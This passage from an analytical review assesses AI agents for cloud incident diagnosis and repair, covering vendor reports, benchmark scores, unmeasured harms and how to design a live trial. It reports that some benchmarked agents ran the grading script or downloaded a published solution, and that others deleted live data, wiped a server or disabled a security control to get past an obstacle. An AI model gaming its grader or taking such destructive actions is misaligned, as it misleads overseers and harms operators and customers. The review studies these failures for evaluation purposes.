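| KRCA | Six months | Diagnosis time fell by 77.3%; accuracy of 0.88 for the faulty service and 0.79 for the type of failure | What the earlier diagnosis time was, and how comparable the incidents were |
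| XiHe | 12 months, over 3,000 incidents | Time to find the root cause fell by 25.8%; 94.6% accuracy; 95.1% satisfaction | Who judged the accuracy |
| OncallX | Not stated | Response in 21 seconds and triage in 4 | How often the response was right |
| DualLane | Over a year | 96.5% accuracy in offline tests; median plan execution of 4.2 seconds; 7.1% agent-induced errors | What the 7.1% is a share of |

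KRCA's 77.3% cut in diagnosis time is large, even if the comparison is imperfect. It would reduce an hour-long diagnosis to less than 14 minutes. But diagnosis is only one part of an outage. If an incident lasts 60 minutes and diagnosis takes 20 of them, the same cut saves about 15 minutes, or 26% of the total. Incidents could even last longer if faster diagnoses were wrong more often and led to bad repairs. KRCA identifies the type of failure with 0.79 accuracy, so it gets roughly one in five wrong, and the type often determines the repair.

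DualLane's 7.1% is the only one of these figures that sounds like a measure of harm, but its meaning depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose the system handles 10,000 requests and 1,000 of them fail. The agent caused 710 errors if the figure is a share of all requests, but 71 if it is a share of the failures. An "error" could also mean a wrong query that affected nobody or a change that took down a service. A company couldn't use this number to decide how much authority to give DualLane.

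The companies that built these agents also produced the results, and *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* notes that the results have no independent replication or common benchmark. KRCA's cut in diagnosis time is three times the size of XiHe's, but this doesn't show that KRCA is the better system, because its company may have started with slower diagnosis.

This review seems to describe a more mature field than the audit does. It covers 88 studies of agents that operate clouds, and 39.3% of those with a clear type of evaluation used production data or reported a deployment. The difference comes mainly from what the two reviews grade. Both scales end in 4, but the top grades mean different things.

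| Evaluation | Grade in the audit | Grade in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or test system | E1 | EL2 |
| Past production data | E2 | EL3 |
| Production deployment | E3 | EL4 |
| Controlled comparison of outcomes | E4 | No separate grade |

For example, the audit rates STRATUS E1 and the other review rates it EL2, based on the same benchmark evidence. KRCA's EL4 rating in the other review corresponds most closely to E3 in the audit. A reader who mistook it for E4 would think someone had run a controlled trial.

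The reviews also cover different systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* accepts only peer-reviewed work, and its search ran until October 2026. The audit also accepts preprints, but its search stopped in August, and none of the four agents in the table are among the 22 it covers. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* doesn't classify agents by authority either. Three of the four reports concern diagnosis or triage, and DualLane's "plan execution" could mean running queries or making changes. Describing an agent as "in production" therefore identifies where it works but not what it may do there. The two reviews are consistent with each other. Companies use agents widely to investigate, but nobody has published a controlled outcome for an agent that makes repairs.

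### Current benchmark results

Benchmarks can test repairs without risking customers, and some now include recent models. SREGym, whose repair scores appeared in the discussion of STRATUS, also requires a diagnosis from each agent before the repair. Clark and colleagues use a language model to score the diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions, three each on the fault's location, nature and effects. An agent needs at least seven of the nine points to pass, so it fails if it misses any of the three topics completely. These verdicts matched a human expert's in 95% of a sample of 100.

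| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis and repair | Correct repair after a wrong diagnosis | Correct diagnosis and repair, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 60.7% | 14.9% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 53.3% | 10.4% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 54.8% | 23.7% | 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 27.4% | 13.0% | 26.7% |

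I calculated the fourth column by subtracting the cases where both the diagnosis and the repair were correct from all successful repairs. For STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, three in ten successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Some of these agents usefully corrected themselves after a first attempt failed. Others applied a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom without ever finding the cause. An engineer who approved such a repair because the diagnosis sounded convincing would have relied on a wrong diagnosis.

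The agents often settled on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, a wrong password kept a service from reaching its database. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, even though they had seen the network connection work and the login fail. In another, a faulty disk returned read errors. In all nine runs without noise, the agents blamed software and never suggested checking the disk.

Newer models do much better on *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller benchmark. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each task. The tasks range from restoring power to a physical server to recovering a damaged database. The models include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, but none from OpenAI.

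Fable 5 in Claude Code did best, completing 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%), followed by Grok 4.5 with 27 and Opus 5 with 26. Sonnet 4.6, also in Claude Code, completed 13. SREGym also tested Sonnet 4.6, so the scores it published probably understate what the best current agents can do. We can't tell by how much, because the two benchmarks set different tasks.

Even Fable 5 completed fewer than four in five attempts. It had three attempts at each of the 12 tasks and failed all three on two of them. On a live service, the failed attempts would have had real consequences.

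The two older benchmarks have fewer recent results. AIOpsLab, on which AOI was tested, scores each stage of an incident separately. Clark and colleagues object that a real incident is continuous, with early evidence and actions affecting later decisions. They also found that AIOpsLab's diagnosis labels can be ambiguous, so a correct answer may be marked wrong because its wording doesn't match the label. ITBench covers cloud costs and compliance as well as repair, and it has the loophole that let STRATUS pass many problems by restarting pods.

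The best current evidence on both comes from SREGym, which rebuilt 34 of their problems with its own scoring. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of them, Codex with GPT-5.4 57.8%, and STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 63.7%. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as the faulty disk, the same three agents scored 28.2%, 15.4% and 17.9%, respectively. A high score on the older problems is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will handle an unusual incident.

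Agents are also much better at repairing faults when they have access to the live system. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* describes OperAID, a benchmark in which agents try to repair faults in the core of a live 5G test network. Across 900 experiments, giving the agents tools raised their average success rate from 10.9% to 61.1%.

### Harm that the scores miss

A benchmark score may not reflect damage an agent caused, either because the benchmark doesn't measure what the agent did before the system recovered or because it checks too little of the state the agent left behind.

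| Benchmark | Newest models in these results | What counts as a successful repair | Does harm along the way lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy at the end | No |
| InfraBench | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and others | The system passes a set of checks on its final state | Only if the damage remains and a check covers it |
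| ITBench | Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on rebuilt problems | In some problems, the alert has cleared | Not in the STRATUS results |
| AIOpsLab | Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on rebuilt problems | The agent passes a separate mitigation task | Not in the STRATUS results |

InfraBench examines the final state more closely than most. Agents passed 91.5% of its checks on whether the immediate repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would survive a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up after itself. Each kind of check comes from a different mix of tasks, so these figures don't follow the same repairs through three stages. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents left a marker showing that the incident was still open in 53 of 54 cases, which is much less serious than losing data.

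Some agents made a worse mistake on the same task. A rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry, which blocked the server's users. While correcting the mismatch, these agents made another server unreachable. InfraBench gave them credit for the correction and deducted points for the damage.

The deduction may be too small, because the weight of a check depends on how many attempts fail it. If a share $p$ of all attempts pass a check, its weight is

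$$w = (1 - p) + 0.1.$$

A check that 95% of attempts pass has a weight of 0.15, and one that only 10% pass has a weight of 1.0. This weighting helps separate strong agents from weak ones, but it reflects how hard a check is to pass, not how serious a failure would be. If 95% of attempts kept customers' data intact, an agent that destroyed the data would lose less than a sixth as many points as one that missed an obscure setting that only 10% get right.

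After the runs, Gao and colleagues also used a language model to search for dangerous commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511, and these flags don't affect the score. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the test itself. One agent ran the grading script, and another twice downloaded a published solution. The other five endangered the system, and included deleting live copies of data, wiping a server to make it rejoin its group, and switching off a security control across seven machines to get past one obstacle. These five amount to about one dangerous command per hundred logged attempts. The true rate may be higher, because a fifth of the attempts left no log and the review wasn't complete.

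Inspecting a system can also damage it. In the database task, the data needed for the repair was in a log that the database merges or discards when it opens, so opening the database to diagnose the fault could destroy that data. This happened at least once with 13 of the 18 combinations. A permission system that treats every diagnostic command as a harmless read would allow an agent to open the database.

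Benchmarks can score harm directly, as SRE-Marathon does. Until more do, a high repair score shows that an agent can restore a test system, but a company still has to find out how much the repair would have harmed its customers. Clark and colleagues likewise call a high SREGym score necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to production.

### What a convincing trial would measure

A company could start by replaying past incidents and then run the agent in shadow mode. Neither step shows whether the agent's repairs help, so the last step has to be a live trial with a small set of reversible actions and a comparison group.

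A trial could randomly assign each eligible incident to a group where the agent may act or a group where it may only advise the engineers. Both groups would have the same diagnosis available, so the trial would measure the effect of letting the agent act. Comparing the advice-only group with engineers working without the agent would show whether its advice helps. Incidents that affect each other should go to the same group, because otherwise a bad repair in one group could lengthen an incident in the other.

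| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Recovery time | Minutes until the service meets its standard and its queues are normal, including incidents that the agent hands to a person |
| Side effects | Errors, slowdowns and lost data in every service the action could reach, for several days afterwards |
| Needless actions | Changes that did nothing for the recovery, as judged by engineers who don't know which group the incident was in |
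| Rollbacks | How many the agent needed, how many worked and how long users waited for them |
| Cost of review | Engineers' time, minutes of outage spent waiting, and good repairs that reviewers stopped |

The analysis has to include every eligible incident. If an agent attempts 40 of 100 incidents and resolves 36, it can report a 90% success rate even though it resolved only 36% of all incidents. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can look more accurate by attempting only the easy cases, and they recommend reporting both numbers. Handing over a hard incident can still be the right decision, so the trial should also record how long the agent took to hand it over.

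Faster recovery has to be weighed against side effects. Suppose an agent shortens recovery from 40 minutes to 25 in outages that cost $500 a minute, saving $7,500 per incident. If it also causes a side effect costing $500,000 in one incident in 50, the average loss is $10,000 per incident, which is more than the saving. A trial with 50 incidents in the agent's group would have a 36% chance of including no such side effect, and the results would then look like a clear success.

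Showing that an agent is safe therefore takes much longer than showing that it is fast. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates of harm, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

incidents. If harmful side effects occur in 2% of incidents without the agent's changes and 4% with them, that is about 1,140 per group. A company with 20 eligible incidents a week would need more than two years. Detecting a 15-minute cut in recovery time would take about 250 incidents per group, or half a year, if recovery times have a standard deviation of an hour.

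The agent's model and tools would probably change several times in two years, and each change could alter the rate of harm. A company can replay earlier failures after every update to catch some of these effects. It can also test one frequent repair at a time, as Narya's designers did, with limits in code that stay the same whichever model proposes the action.
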